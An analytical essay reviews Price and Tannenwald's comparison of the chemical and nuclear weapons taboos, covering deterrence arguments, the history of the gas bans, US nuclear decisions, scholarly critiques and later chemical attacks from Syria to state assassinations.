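# Price and Tannenwald on the Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Taboos

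## Why fear of retaliation does not fully explain non-use

The nuclear and chemical weapons taboos are widespread beliefs that no state should use these weapons in war, even if it would gain by doing so. In *Norms and Deterrence* (1996), the political scientists Richard Price and Nina Tannenwald compared the two taboos and asked how much of the restraint of the twentieth century they explain. Their essay is a chapter of Peter Katzenstein's *The Culture of National Security*, whose contributors wanted to show that shared beliefs and national identities shape security policy. Most scholars in the field then explained the conduct of states by military power and material interest.

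Non-use means that a state has a weapon available in a war and does not use it or, with nuclear weapons, does not use it first. The record up to 1996 was mixed. Armies used gas on a massive scale in the First World War. Italy used it against Ethiopia in 1935–36, Japan used it in China, and Iraq used it in its war with Iran in the 1980s. Yet the Western Allies and the Axis powers did not use it against each other in the Second World War, although Germany killed people with gas in its concentration camps. The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945, and no state used another in war over the next half-century.

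The usual explanation for non-use is deterrence, which means dissuading an adversary from an act by threatening harm it would find unacceptable. The threatening state must be able to carry out the threat, communicate it clearly, and seem willing to act on it. On this account, each side refrains from using gas or nuclear weapons because it fears retaliation in kind, meaning with the same type of weapon. This is a rationalist explanation because it takes states' interests as given and explains their conduct by what they expect to gain and lose.

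Price and Tannenwald accept that deterrence sometimes worked this way, but they argue that it leaves too much unexplained. They add a constructivist explanation, based on how shared meanings and identities shape what states take their interests to be. Constructivists define a norm as a shared expectation about how actors of a certain kind ought to behave. A taboo is a norm against an act considered so abhorrent that people tend to reject it before weighing its advantages and disadvantages.

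### Restraint toward enemies who could not retaliate

Fear of retaliation in kind does not explain why states often refrained from using nuclear or chemical weapons against enemies who had none. For gas, Price and Tannenwald cite the Spanish Civil War, the Korean War, the French wars in Indochina and Algeria, the Vietnam War (where American forces used tear gas but not lethal gas) and the Soviet intervention in Afghanistan. Their main example is the Pacific islands in the Second World War, where Japanese troops fought from caves and tunnels. The American military tested gas against such positions, and even the most cautious reading of the results was that it would be effective, but the United States never used it there.

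For nuclear weapons, the main evidence comes from the first ten years after 1945, when the United States had a near-monopoly. It faced crises in those years over Berlin, Korea, the French garrison at Dien Bien Phu in Vietnam, and Quemoy and Matsu, islands off the Chinese coast. American leaders thought their conventional forces were weak and relied increasingly on nuclear weapons in their strategy, yet they did not use any. Israel did not use nuclear weapons against Egypt in 1973, and Britain did not use them against Argentina in the Falklands War of 1982. The Soviet Union accepted a costly and humiliating defeat in Afghanistan without using them, and the United States did not use them against Iraq in 1991.

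Some of these cases are stronger evidence than others. In Spain, the insurgents said that they had gas and refused to break international law by using it, but Britain warned of grave consequences if they did, so they also had some fear of a penalty. Japan had gas too, and had used it in China, so the claim that the United States faced no threat of retaliation must mean that Japan could not have retaliated to much effect. The Soviet Union, which had nuclear weapons, backed Egypt and North Vietnam. The Falklands War is a stronger case, since Argentina had neither nuclear weapons nor an ally likely to use them on its behalf, but Britain won with conventional weapons and had little reason to use anything else. Even so, the cases are hard to dismiss entirely, since the Berlin crisis of 1948 came a year before the first Soviet nuclear test.

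Nuclear weapons have also failed to prevent non-nuclear states from attacking the states that have them. China attacked American forces in Korea, Egypt attacked Israel, Argentina attacked British forces, and Iraq fired on Israel and on American bases in Saudi Arabia. Price and Tannenwald treat this as a puzzle for anyone who thinks nuclear weapons are inherently fearsome deterrents. The attackers may have counted on a taboo, but they may equally have judged that the stakes were too small to make a nuclear reply credible, which a rationalist account can explain.

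### How a weapon comes to count as a deterrent

Deterrence looks more convincing as an explanation where both sides could retaliate, as in Europe between 1939 and 1945. But Price and Tannenwald first ask why fear of gas would have restrained governments when fear of incendiary raids or submarine attacks on civilian shipping did not. Both sides could inflict all of these, and all were horrible. The atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki caused less destruction than the firestorms in Tokyo a few months earlier. If destructiveness alone made a weapon a deterrent, incendiary weapons should have been deterrents too.

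Strategists before 1945 had expected fear of retaliation to restrain bombing. George Quester, a historian of air power whom Price and Tannenwald quote, found talk of "deterrence" and a "balance of terror" in writing about bombers from that period. Air forces bombed cities anyway. Fear of retaliation did not produce restraint in that case, which suggests that something else helped prevent the use of gas. Price and Tannenwald propose that it was the way statesmen had talked about gas and legislated against it, from the Hague ban of 1899 to the Geneva Protocol of 1925. By 1939 the use of gas had become a symbolic threshold, and crossing it would have been politically different from sending more bombers.

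Price and Tannenwald make the same objection to the phrase "unacceptable costs". In the early Cold War a few nuclear weapons seemed enough to deter, but later the accepted number was far higher. President Truman agonized over using the bomb again on an enemy that had no nuclear weapons, while President Eisenhower actively considered using it on the allies of an enemy that did. A theory that takes interests as given can assume that leaders will not bear certain costs, but it does not explain which costs those are or why. A rationalist could fairly reply that every theory takes something as given. Price and Tannenwald partly agree, since they fault deterrence theory less for being wrong than for leaving out the questions one would have to ask to explain what leaders find unacceptable.

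### Gas and the bomb compared

Historians of gas warfare broadly agreed that deterrence was only one reason for non-use in the Second World War. The two sides warned each other of retaliation, but governments also abhorred gas and knew that the public and the Geneva Protocol were against it, and the armies were not ready to fight with it. Some historians thought that law and morality had little direct effect on wartime decisions. Price and Tannenwald answer that the armies' unreadiness also needs explaining. They argue that legal and moral opposition had kept gas from becoming a standard weapon between the wars, so the norm had much of its effect before the fighting started.

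Most scholars in the nuclear literature found deterrence sufficient to explain non-use, because the hydrogen bomb is so destructive that it seems a deterrent by nature. The United States was also prepared to use nuclear weapons, which had been central to its war plans since the late 1940s. Price and Tannenwald therefore call the nuclear case the "harder" one for their challenge to the deterrence explanation. They grant that American restraint was partly due to chance and partly to deterrence, and they mention other reasons, such as a shortage of bombs and doubts about their effect on the battlefield.

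In one respect, though, nuclear non-use is easier to explain than chemical non-use. Nuclear forces were ready, so unreadiness cannot explain the restraint, which must have come from the people who could have ordered the weapons' use. Price and Tannenwald say that top civilian leaders and the public held the norm, but that the military as an institution did not. The decision to use nuclear weapons belongs to the president, and presidents seem to have thought about them fairly independently of the military's plans. Military habits therefore explain much less about the non-use of nuclear weapons than about the non-use of gas.

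### The claim that the weapons were not useful

A sceptic can explain non-use without retaliation by arguing that these weapons had little military value. Gas depends on the wind and burdens supply lines, and conventional bombs could do most of what a nuclear bomb does. On this view, the norm forbids only what states did not want to do anyway.

For the most part, soldiers did not believe that chemical and nuclear weapons were useless. A British assessment after the First World War treated the return of gas as certain because armies had never abandoned a successful weapon. Price and Tannenwald cite Dunkirk, D-Day and the Pacific islands as cases where military opinion recognized that gas would have been enormously useful. The United States led the interwar efforts to ban gas even though it recognized that a ban would mean giving up a material advantage. It later built up its nuclear arsenal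 as a cheaper substitute for conventional forces. During the Vietnam War, the Joint Chiefs of Staff repeatedly suggested that they might need nuclear weapons to keep China out of the war. This evidence does not prove that the weapons would have worked as hoped, but it shows that governments did not abstain out of a settled belief that they were useless.

The second reply is harder to test. Price and Tannenwald rightly warn against inferring that a weapon was useless because nobody used it, then citing that uselessness to explain why nobody used it. But they add that if states really did come to think the weapons useless, the taboo contributed a good deal to that belief. Taken together, the two replies count evidence for the taboo whether it shows that leaders valued the weapon or that they did not. Avoiding this problem would require showing, in a particular decision, that moral disapproval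 came before the low estimate of military value.

Another objection is that the United States never faced a situation after 1945 in which its vital interests depended on using the bomb, so the taboo has not really been tested. Price and Tannenwald concede that this may be true. They find it more interesting that American leaders once considered using nuclear weapons over less than overwhelming national interests, whereas by the 1990s most people assumed that only the direst emergency could justify using them, if anything could. This is good evidence that attitudes changed, but it doesn't show much about what a president would do in such an emergency.

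### A necessary condition with no measurable share

Price and Tannenwald conclude that the taboos were a necessary condition for the pattern of non-use, though not its only cause, and that without them "there would have been more use". In their account, norms make some options thinkable and others unthinkable, without determining which one a leader picks.

Price and Tannenwald also argue that the other factors behind non-use depend on the taboo. Governments would not have looked for alternatives to gas or nuclear weapons if they had regarded these weapons as ordinary equipment, like grenades. Public opinion constrains a president only if the public thinks there is something wrong with the weapon. Price and Tannenwald therefore refuse to treat the taboo as one variable among several, whose effect is the residual variance, or what the other variables leave unexplained.

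Can one say both things? It may seem that a cause has to be separable before anyone can call it necessary. A little algebra, which is an illustration and not the authors' own, suggests otherwise. Let R stand for restraint, T for the strength of the taboo, and O for everything else that counsels caution. If the influences simply add up,

R = T + O,

then it makes sense to ask how much of R comes from the taboo. If they work only in combination,

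R = T × O,

then restraint disappears when T is zero, so the taboo is necessary, and yet no portion of the product belongs to T rather than to O. Oxygen is necessary for a fire in just this way, and nobody asks what percentage of the fire is due to oxygen. The two claims are compatible.

The claim that restraint requires a taboo becomes true by definition unless we can judge the taboo's strength without inferring it from restraint. The early nuclear years also pose a problem for this claim. They supply the best evidence against deterrence, because the United States had so little retaliation to fear. But Price and Tannenwald themselves say that there was little consensus then about what nuclear weapons were or whether states would use them again, and that the taboo emerged gradually, partly from repeated non-use. So there was restraint before there was much of a taboo. They can reply that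 their claim concerns the whole pattern over fifty years rather than each crisis, and that luck and a shortage of bombs explain the early restraint. This is reasonable, but it weakens their claim from the taboo being necessary for non-use to the taboo making use less frequent than it would otherwise have been.

### Rival comparisons and missing cases

Jeffrey Legro, a political scientist, offered a different explanation of the restraint over gas. In *Cooperation Under Fire* (1995) and the article *Which Norms Matter?* (1997), he compared gas with submarine warfare and strategic bombing. Governments had tried to restrict all three between the wars, but only the restraint on gas held in the Second World War. Legro found that the robustness of the norms explained some of this variation and that the organizational cultures of the armed forces explained more. Armed services press for the ways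 of fighting that their habits and doctrine favour, even when a treaty restricts them, and leave other weapons unused.

Price and Tannenwald respond to Legro's 1995 book in a note. They say that military organizations often resist new weapons because of tradition or extra work for the supply services, but that this resistance rarely leads to total abstinence. They argue that it did with gas because of the stigma. This reply has some force, but it does not resolve the comparison with other weapons, which they themselves raise when they ask why gas should have frightened governments more than submarines or fire-bombing. Legro can answer that question without relying on the special horror of gas. To prefer their answer, we would need reasons, independent of the outcome, to think that the stigma on gas was stronger than the stigma on sinking merchant ships.

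A 1945 proposal by General George Marshall, the US Army's Chief of Staff, to use chemical weapons against the Japanese challenges the word "taboo" more directly. Dolan (2013), in *Unthinkable and Tragic*, explained the proposal using psychological research on protected values, which people refuse to trade for other goods. People can easily reject an option that violates such a value when the only reason to choose it is convenience. When the value conflicts with another norm, however, every choice violates something, and the value may no longer constrain the individual. For a general preparing to invade Japan, the obvious competing norm was the duty to spare his own soldiers. On Dolan's account, whether a state then breaks the taboo may depend on how far other decision makers, and society at large, see the same conflict.

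The episode is evidence that the taboo had not made using gas unthinkable in 1945. It does not refute the claim that the norm was necessary for restraint, because the United States did not use gas. Price and Tannenwald call the taboos "contested norms-in-process" and say that people sometimes followed them without thinking, more so with nuclear weapons than with gas. But if a senior commander could consider gas and recommend it, restraint in the Pacific depended partly on who else had a say and on Japan surrendering before the invasion.

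The broadest criticism appears in the same book as the chapter, in a self-critical essay by Paul Kowert and Legro. Katzenstein reports that some colleagues urged him to drop the essay, and that hostile readers thought it the most compelling piece in the collection. Kowert and Legro ask how one can tell that a norm is strong without relying on the behaviour it is supposed to explain. Pointing to treaties and institutions does not solve the problem, since someone then has to measure those. Leaders' statements are unreliable because they may be lying, and their actions are the outcome in question. There are also so many norms that a scholar can nearly always find one afterwards to fit whatever happened. Kowert and Legro admit that rationalists have a similar difficulty, because rationalists tend to infer a state's preferences from its past choices. They recommend studying words and conduct together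 over time.

Kowert and Legro also see a bias toward "the norm that worked", and say that a companion study of weapons taboos that never took hold would be instructive. Their own essay contains a candidate, the 1907 Hague Regulations' ban on attacking undefended towns, which lost its force as warfare changed. Price and Tannenwald concede that a weakness of their design may be that they studied no null cases, meaning cases in which a taboo could have formed and did not, or in which a ban failed. Heavy use of a weapon that had no taboo would fit the claim that a taboo is necessary for non-use, but would not test it much. The claim would be damaged if states found a weapon useful, attached no stigma to it, and still did not use it.

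Price and Tannenwald briefly mention one case in which no taboo formed, the machine gun. The armies of the First World War would all have been better off if they had deterred one another from using it. Price and Tannenwald use the example against the view that taboos arise because they serve everyone's interests. A rationalist will object that a ban can benefit all sides and still collapse, because each army gains by cheating. But this was also true of gas, and the ban on gas held between the major powers in the Second World War. The rationalist can still say that the machine gun was the better weapon, which brings back the dispute about usefulness.

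## How the two prohibitions arose and how each was justified

Price and Tannenwald use a different method to explain where each moral prohibition came from. For gas they use genealogy, a way of writing history that goes back to Nietzsche and Michel Foucault. A genealogist traces how people came to regard something as wrong and looks for the roles of accident and power. For nuclear weapons they examine the decisions of American presidents and their advisers and ask what made them hesitate.

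Genealogists suspect that we can learn little about how an institution began from the purpose it serves today. In *A Genealogy of the Chemical Weapons Taboo*, Price (1995) separates asking how a practice acquired its meaning from asking why an event happened. With his method, he can show that gas might have become an ordinary weapon, but not that the taboo stopped a particular general from using it.

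Tannenwald (1999), in *The Nuclear Taboo*, traced decisions about using nuclear weapons and set out what would count as evidence of a taboo. If only material considerations mattered, the records should show officials arguing about escalation, the supply of bombs and military effect. If a taboo influenced them, some officials should mention it as a drawback of using the bomb, or say that using the bomb would simply be wrong. Since officials may lie about their motives, as Kowert and Legro warned, her best witnesses are those who resented the taboo, because they had no reason to invent it. Their testimony is good evidence that the constraint existed, but not of how strong it was. She also grants that the United States, as an open democracy, may be an easy case for the influence of norms.

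### How governments came to ban gas

In 1899 delegates to a peace conference at The Hague agreed not to use shells that spread asphyxiating gas. Nobody had yet developed such a shell, and the delegates accepted the ban largely because they did not expect it to matter. The United States rejected it then and at a second conference in 1907, though one of the American commissioners noticed that others had begun to regard this position as shameful. When Germany released chlorine from cylinders in the First World War, it argued that gas was no crueller than shattering soldiers with guns and howitzers.

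After World War I, the chemical industry in the United States and Britain wanted tariffs, and the armies' gas departments wanted to survive. Both exaggerated the damage gas would do in the next war. At first nobody contradicted them, because the opponents of gas were making the same claims. In fact, soldiers could protect themselves against gas better than against the other new offensive weapons. The campaign backfired by creating a demand for a ban, and in 1926 the president of the American Chemical Society complained that the feeling against gas came from hysteria and propaganda.

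Governments took up the question at the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22. A subcommittee of experts unanimously advised treating gas like high explosive and banning its use only against cities and other large groups of noncombatants. Charles Evans Hughes, the US Secretary of State, overrode the experts and proposed a ban on any first use. He would have settled for less if other governments had resisted strongly, but they accepted the ban. The delegates believed they were repeating the Hague declaration and a clause of the Versailles Treaty aimed at Germany, and they knew that states could still prepare for gas warfare. The treaty never took effect because France objected to its provisions on submarines.

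The clause on gas survived anyway, and in 1925 a conference on the arms trade in Geneva used it as the basis for the Geneva Protocol. The delegates had decided they had no authority to create a new rule, so they presented the protocol as a restatement of an old one, to serve until a later conference could deal with gas. Most states reserved the right to ignore it against an enemy that broke it, which in practice made it a promise not to use gas first.

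Price and Tannenwald call this chain contingent, meaning that it could easily have turned out differently. Each agreement relied on an earlier one that governments had accepted without much thought, and they argue that the later bans would probably have failed without the Hague declaration. After the Second World War, people cited the absence of gas on the European battlefields as another reason for the ban. At a US Senate hearing in 1990, someone remarked that even Hitler had not used chemical weapons (in battle, at least), although nobody present knew why.

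This history is good evidence that the details of the ban on chemical weapons were accidental, but it is less clear that the disapproval of them was. Price himself records that the British rejected a proposal to use choking smoke in the Crimean War because they thought it too horrible for an honourable combatant, and that the Hague delegates banned poison with hardly any discussion. An old aversion to poison may have made gas easy to condemn, in which case some ban might have emerged without the declaration of 1899. Price and Tannenwald dismiss the idea, which they attribute to the political scientist Michael Mandelbaum, that humans have a genetic aversion to chemical weapons. That does not rule out this explanation, because an aversion can be old and widespread without being genetic.

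### Gas and the "civilized" nations

The Hague declaration bound its parties only in wars among themselves, and it stopped applying if an outsider joined in. Those parties regarded the regulation of warfare as a mark of civilization. By condemning gas as inhumane and uncivilized, they made it harder to use against one another but still allowed for its use against peoples they did not consider civilized. In the Senate debate on the Geneva Protocol, David Reed complained that it would stop the United States from gassing "the next savage race with which we find ourselves in war". He said American soldiers would have to stab or blow up people they could otherwise have blinded for an hour and disarmed.

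Italy took advantage of this opening when it used gas in Ethiopia in 1935–36. A few months before the invasion, an Italian newspaper argued that Ethiopia did not deserve the rank of a civilized nation. Some people feared that gas would now be used routinely in the next European war, but the US military drew no lesson from the use of gas against an unprepared enemy in a colonial war. In July 1988 Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, said "You are living on a civilized continent," using the same distinction to defend his country's use of gas in the war with Iran.

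Fear of retaliation explains both cases more simply, since neither Ethiopia nor Iran could retaliate in kind. Price and Tannenwald can reply that many other enemies who could not retaliate were still spared gas, but those cases also count against their own explanation. They include the Algerians and the Japanese, even though racist propaganda had made gassing the Japanese more acceptable to much of the American public by the end of the Pacific war. The idea of civilization helps explain how violators excused themselves, but it is much less useful for predicting when a state would break the rule.

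The excuses for gas warfare changed over time. Germany and Senator Reed had argued that gas was no worse than other weapons, or even more humane. Italy and Iraq did not make this argument. Iraq denied using gas until the last year of the war, and then said that it supported the general rule but had a right to defend its territory. In his book *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), Price argued that such prohibitions rarely make violations impossible, but make them less likely by making exceptions harder to justify. Iraq's denials fit this account, since they suggest that it expected condemnation, although it used gas anyway.

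### The bomb before the taboo

No comparable law existed for the atomic bomb in 1945, and most American leaders saw it as a more effective way to continue the firebombing of Japan. Conventional raids became heavier after Nagasaki, with 1,014 aircraft dropping six thousand tons of explosives on six Japanese cities on 14 and 15 August. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, wanted to drop as many atomic bombs as were ready. *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (Tannenwald 2005) reports that about 86 percent of Americans surveyed shortly after the war approved of the atomic bombings. By 1994 the figure was slightly more than half.

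In June 1945 a group of atomic scientists wrote in the Franck report that public disapproval might make the bomb unusable, as had happened with gas. Officials soon began to worry about this comparison because radiation looked much like poison, and Groves and the War Department tried to play down the evidence of radiation sickness.

President Truman halted the atomic bombings the day after Nagasaki, telling his cabinet that the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible. In 1946 he gave a civilian commission custody of the bombs, and only the president could order their use. But he also started an immense nuclear build-up. President Eisenhower and his Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, wanted to remove the bomb's special status. In October 1953 Eisenhower approved a policy of treating nuclear weapons "as available for use as other munitions".

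Price and Tannenwald suggest that nuclear history might have been quite different if Eisenhower had been president before Truman. That may be true, but Truman's horror seems to have come from having used the bomb, and Eisenhower might have had the same experience in 1945. Eisenhower's later policy also depended on small battlefield weapons, which had only recently become available when he took office.

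### What held American leaders back

In the spring of 1953, Eisenhower's National Security Council discussed using nuclear weapons in Korea seven times. Dulles complained of a "false distinction" between atomic and other weapons, and on 31 March Eisenhower agreed that they would somehow have to destroy the "tabu" on using them. Dulles conceded at the same meeting that they could not use an atomic bomb at present, given world opinion. This remark, which the government kept secret until December 1996, supports the chapter's claim that public opinion worried the two men more than any material danger did. Neither of them thought that using the bomb was wrong, but the taboo affected their decisions because they expected a backlash from other people.

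American leaders might still have used nuclear weapons. In May the council approved a plan for a major attack on China if the peace talks broke down. American forces would use mustard gas to drive Chinese soldiers out of their dug-in positions and then attack them with atomic weapons, which would have broken both taboos in one operation. China agreed to acceptable terms a few weeks later. Tannenwald concludes that the taboo prevented a casual resort to nuclear weapons and gained time. The record supports this, but it does not show that the taboo would have prevented their use if the talks had failed.

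In 1958 Dulles was tempted by a proposal to destroy the Chinese artillery shelling Quemoy with small nuclear weapons. Gerard Smith, the State Department's director of policy planning, asked Pentagon specialists how many civilian casualties such a strike would cause, and they estimated about 186,000. "I never heard another word about it after that," Smith recalled. Price and Tannenwald take this as a sign that harm to civilians, more than fear of retaliation, reduced Dulles's interest. They are right to put it cautiously, since the story rests on Smith's memory. Dulles also cared about appearances, and had warned a year earlier that using nuclear weapons in a local war would make the United States look as ruthless as Germany had been.

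By the Vietnam War, some officials objected to nuclear explosions whatever their effects. In a 1965 talk at the State Department, Samuel Cohen, a weapons physicist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the military, described hypothetical weapons that would use a nuclear explosion to propel metal projectiles or conventional explosives. In one version the explosion would take place in the United States, far from the battlefield. By his account, the officials rejected all of them. President Nixon had fewer scruples, but in 1969, after large public protests, he cancelled a plan for a massive attack on North Vietnam that possibly included nuclear strikes on supply routes.

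Before the 1991 war with Iraq, President Bush decided not to retaliate with nuclear or chemical weapons even if Iraq used chemical weapons first. His chief of staff, John Sununu, reportedly said of nuclear weapons that "we just don't do things like that". Tannenwald sees this as evidence of a taboo that had become part of how Americans saw themselves. She admits that the United States did not need nuclear weapons to win and that it deliberately left Iraq unsure whether it would use them. She responds with the chapter's argument that the stigma itself had encouraged the search for alternatives, such as accurate bombs, although an army would want those anyway.

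Scott Sagan, a political scientist, prefers to call the pattern a tradition, which leaders kept out of prudence and concern about precedent. Tannenwald answers that the leaders themselves spoke of a taboo and felt an obligation. This seems right for Truman, and for Robert McNamara, Secretary of Defense under Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, who found nuclear weapons morally objectionable. Eisenhower and Nixon were responding to other people's convictions, and "tradition" fits them about as well as "taboo" does.

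### Different charges, one category

People condemned gas for the way it injures and kills, and nuclear weapons for destroying far more than any military aim could justify. Such destruction clashed with American leaders' view of their country as one that respected the laws of war. Taken literally, this objection doesn't rule out using a small bomb on troops in a desert, but the taboo came to cover every nuclear weapon. President Carter shelved the neutron bomb, a small weapon with less blast and more radiation, after public protests in 1977–78, although the scholar Stanley Hoffmann thought that in principle it met the requirements of just war theory. A rationalist can say that a total ban is easier to observe than one with a size limit. Tannenwald replies that people first had to draw the line between nuclear and conventional weapons, and then defend it.

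The phrase "weapons of mass destruction" put chemical and nuclear weapons in the same category. Vannevar Bush, who directed American scientific research during the war, drafted the original wording for a joint statement by the United States, Britain and Canada in November 1945. He later said he had mainly meant biological weapons. In 1948 a United Nations commission defined the category as atomic, radioactive, lethal chemical and biological weapons, along with future weapons of comparable destructive effect. The commission did not list incendiary bombs, although they had killed at least 80,000 people in a single raid on Tokyo.

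Industrialized states used the category "weapons of mass destruction" to argue against the spread of such weapons to poorer countries. Arab governments then used it to argue that if chemical weapons were the "poor man's atomic bomb", it was unfair to forbid them while Israel kept an undeclared nuclear arsenal and the Western powers kept theirs. Several Arab states opposed the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans possessing and producing these weapons, on these grounds. Price and Tannenwald point out that these states were defending having chemical weapons, not using them, and that their argument pushed the debate toward banning more weapons. They conclude that the link to nuclear weapons strengthened the taboo on gas. The distinction between having and using is less clear than they suggest, because a state that keeps gas as a deterrent has to seem willing to use it.

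Price and Tannenwald also describe permissive effects, in which a ban on one weapon makes other, equally destructive weapons seem acceptable. Their example is the fuel-air explosive, which spreads a cloud of fuel and ignites it. Officials compared its blast to that of a small nuclear weapon. In 1991 coalition commanders worried that Iraq might use fuel-air explosives, then used them against Iraqi forces. Coalition bombing also wrecked Iraq's electricity and water systems, and one study estimated more than 46,900 excess deaths among children between January and August. Price and Tannenwald say only that the nuclear taboo "may" have such effects. This caution is sensible because the United States had burned down Japanese cities before any nuclear taboo existed, so it did not need one to find conventional destruction acceptable.

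The comparison, as the chapter presented it in 1996, looks like this:

| | Gas | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Place of origin | International conferences | Mainly the United States |
| Law or practice first | Law, before the weapon existed | Practice, with no specific legal ban |
| Attitude of the military | Never fully adopted the weapon | Put the weapon at the centre of its plans |
| Moral charge | Inhumane, uncivilized | Disproportionate, contrary to America's self-image |
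| Who ranks above whom | "Civilized" over "uncivilized" nations | Accepted nuclear powers over states forbidden to acquire the bomb |
| Strength | Real, but sometimes broken | Probably stronger and more widespread |

Price and Tannenwald think early law is perhaps the main reason the campaign against gas succeeded, yet they judge the nuclear taboo, which has less law behind it, to be stronger. The bomb's destructive power may explain the difference, as a deterrence theorist would expect. With only two cases, it is hard to tell how much the law contributed.

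### What has changed since 1996

Tannenwald revised the nuclear half of the comparison in a 2005 article, which gives much more weight to the antinuclear movement, the United Nations and states without nuclear weapons. A communist-led council organized a petition to ban the bomb, and some 500 million people signed it in 1950. Protests spread after the American hydrogen bomb test of 1954, largely because people feared radioactive fallout. From 1961, non-aligned states passed United Nations resolutions calling for a ban on using nuclear weapons. The United States opposed such a ban throughout.

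This account makes it harder to see the taboo as a rule that the strong made for their own benefit. Power politics still played a part, since the Soviet Union had larger conventional forces and gained by stigmatizing the weapons on which the United States relied. America's self-image also becomes less central, because so much of the pressure came from abroad. Tannenwald's 2007 book, also called *The Nuclear Taboo*, keeps the core of the earlier argument. She maintains that the taboo is necessary to explain non-use, but does not claim that it explains most of it.

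The law has changed too. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, extended the ban on gas from use to possession, though it did not prevent later attacks in Syria. In 1996 the World Court advised that using nuclear weapons would generally be unlawful, but it could not decide about extreme cases of self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, which took effect in 2021. By September 2026 it had 75 parties, none of them nuclear-armed, whereas the Geneva Protocol's parties included states that had fought with gas only a few years before.

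## What later violations and survey experiments show

In August 2013 an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed about 1,400 people in Ghouta, on the edge of Damascus. It was the first large chemical attack in twenty-five years. Syria had not yet joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. Price argued in a blog post later that year that, despite appearances, the attack was strengthening the taboo.

Price borrowed his test from Friedrich Kratochwil and John Ruggie, who argued in 1986 that a norm can remain valid when someone violates it, depending on how violators justify themselves and how others respond. A government that denies using gas is still treating its use as wrong, or at least as something that others will hold against it.

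### Syria and the charge of protecting the wrong norm

Both sides in the Syrian war denied using gas. Governments and the media widely condemned its use, whereas governments had largely ignored Iraq's use of gas in the 1980s. Syria then joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which left only six states outside it, and agreed to destroy its chemical weapons on an ambitious schedule. Price also saw no rush by other states to follow Syria in using gas.

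The denials are weaker evidence than he suggests, because a government that fears punishment will deny an act whether or not it finds the act shameful. According to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026), Syria joined the convention under Russian and American pressure and to avert air strikes. A deterrence theorist can explain that decision without a taboo, but can less easily explain why the threat came when it did, since some 100,000 deaths from other weapons had not led any country to take meaningful action. The norm seems to have influenced the governments that threatened Syria more than it influenced Syria's own government.

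Some critics objected to this contrast. A few months before Ghouta, the political scientist John Mueller had suggested erasing the "red line" against chemical weapons because conventional weapons kill far more people. Betcy Jose and Charli Carpenter, who study the protection of civilians, asked why deaths from gas should count for more than other deaths.

In reply, Price doubted that dying from gas is any more horrible than dying from other weapons, and he accepted that the taboo helps to make "conventional" weapons look normal, which is its permissive effect. But he thought a limit that provokes some action is better than none. He also saw chemical weapons as an early warning, because states that cannot uphold the taboo on gas may not uphold those on nuclear or biological weapons either. He asked the critics to show that governments would have done more about other killing if they had cared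 less about gas.

In a comment under the post, Carpenter agreed that this was an empirical question but still worried about a permissive effect. Michelle Bentley went further in her book *Syria and the chemical weapons taboo*, arguing that applying the taboo had made the crisis worse. Nobody can observe how the Syrian war would have gone without the taboo. Price has a good case about 2013, when there was little sign that governments were about to do anything else, but his case is harder to make for the years that followed.

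### Gas attacks after Syria joined the convention

Syria kept some of its chemical weapons and continued to use them. *Beyond Obama's Red Lines* (2019), from the German foreign policy institute SWP, gives a total of 336 chemical strikes during the war, an estimated 98 percent of them by Bashar al-Assad's forces. His planners treated gas as a battlefield weapon rather than a last resort. If the government denied each attack and then carried out another, the norm was affecting its public statements much more than its conduct.

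The response was mixed too. E-International Relations' *Syria and the Future of the Chemical Weapon Taboo* points out that the strikes threatened after Ghouta were never carried out, that the UN Security Council could not agree on how to assign responsibility, and that prosecutions looked unlikely. The United States did bomb Syrian targets after later attacks, in 2017 and 2018. In *Syria and the Chemical Weapons Taboo*, Price (2019) reassessed the taboo using a fuller list of indicators: the nature of the violations, the reactions of third parties, how well practice matched belief, and how far states had built the norm into institutions. He concluded that the overall trend did not show erosion.

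His case is strongest on institutions. In June 2018 the convention's members gave its inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the task of identifying those responsible for attacks in Syria. The work has been slow. According to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), investigators concluded in January 2026 that a helicopter under the control of Syrian air force units had dropped at least one gas cylinder on caves at Kafr Zeita in October 2016, injuring 35 people. Syria had joined the convention three years before the attack.

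Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government has let the inspectors back in. In March 2026 they still had to resolve 19 of 26 questions about Syria's declarations and assess more than 100 possible sites. Cooperation has not been smooth. In January, inspectors went to a military base to examine 75 undeclared cylinders, but Syrian officials told them the cylinders had gone to a scrapyard.

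In July the OPCW's Executive Council voted by consensus to restore the rights Syria had lost under Assad, Eyon (2026) reported for the Syrian state news agency in *OPCW restores Syria's rights and privileges with broad international support*. By November, inspectors had verified the destruction of 42 previously undeclared aerial bombs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). Outside support is less certain. Koblentz (2026) reports in *Chemical Security Is National Security* that the United States has halted its funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons.

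### Assassinations, and tear gas in Ukraine

Other states have used chemical agents to kill individuals. In 2017 assassins killed Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, with the nerve agent VX at Kuala Lumpur airport. In 2018 someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury with Novichok, a nerve agent developed in Russia. Dawn Sturgess, a local woman, later died after handling the discarded perfume bottle that had held it. A British inquiry concluded in December 2025 that Russia was responsible for her death (Chris Rampling, British ambassador to the OPCW, *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*). In February 2026 Britain and four other European governments announced that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny had been poisoned in prison with epibatidine, a toxin first found in a frog.

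The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Erosion of the Norm of Using Chemical Weapons* treats the killings of 2017 and 2018, together with Syria, as signs that the norm is failing. The killings did breach the convention. The OPCW's head confirmed in March 2026 that any toxic chemical used to kill counts as a chemical weapon, whatever its source. But Price and Tannenwald wrote about weapons of war, and a secret poisoning is weak evidence of whether an army would use gas in battle.

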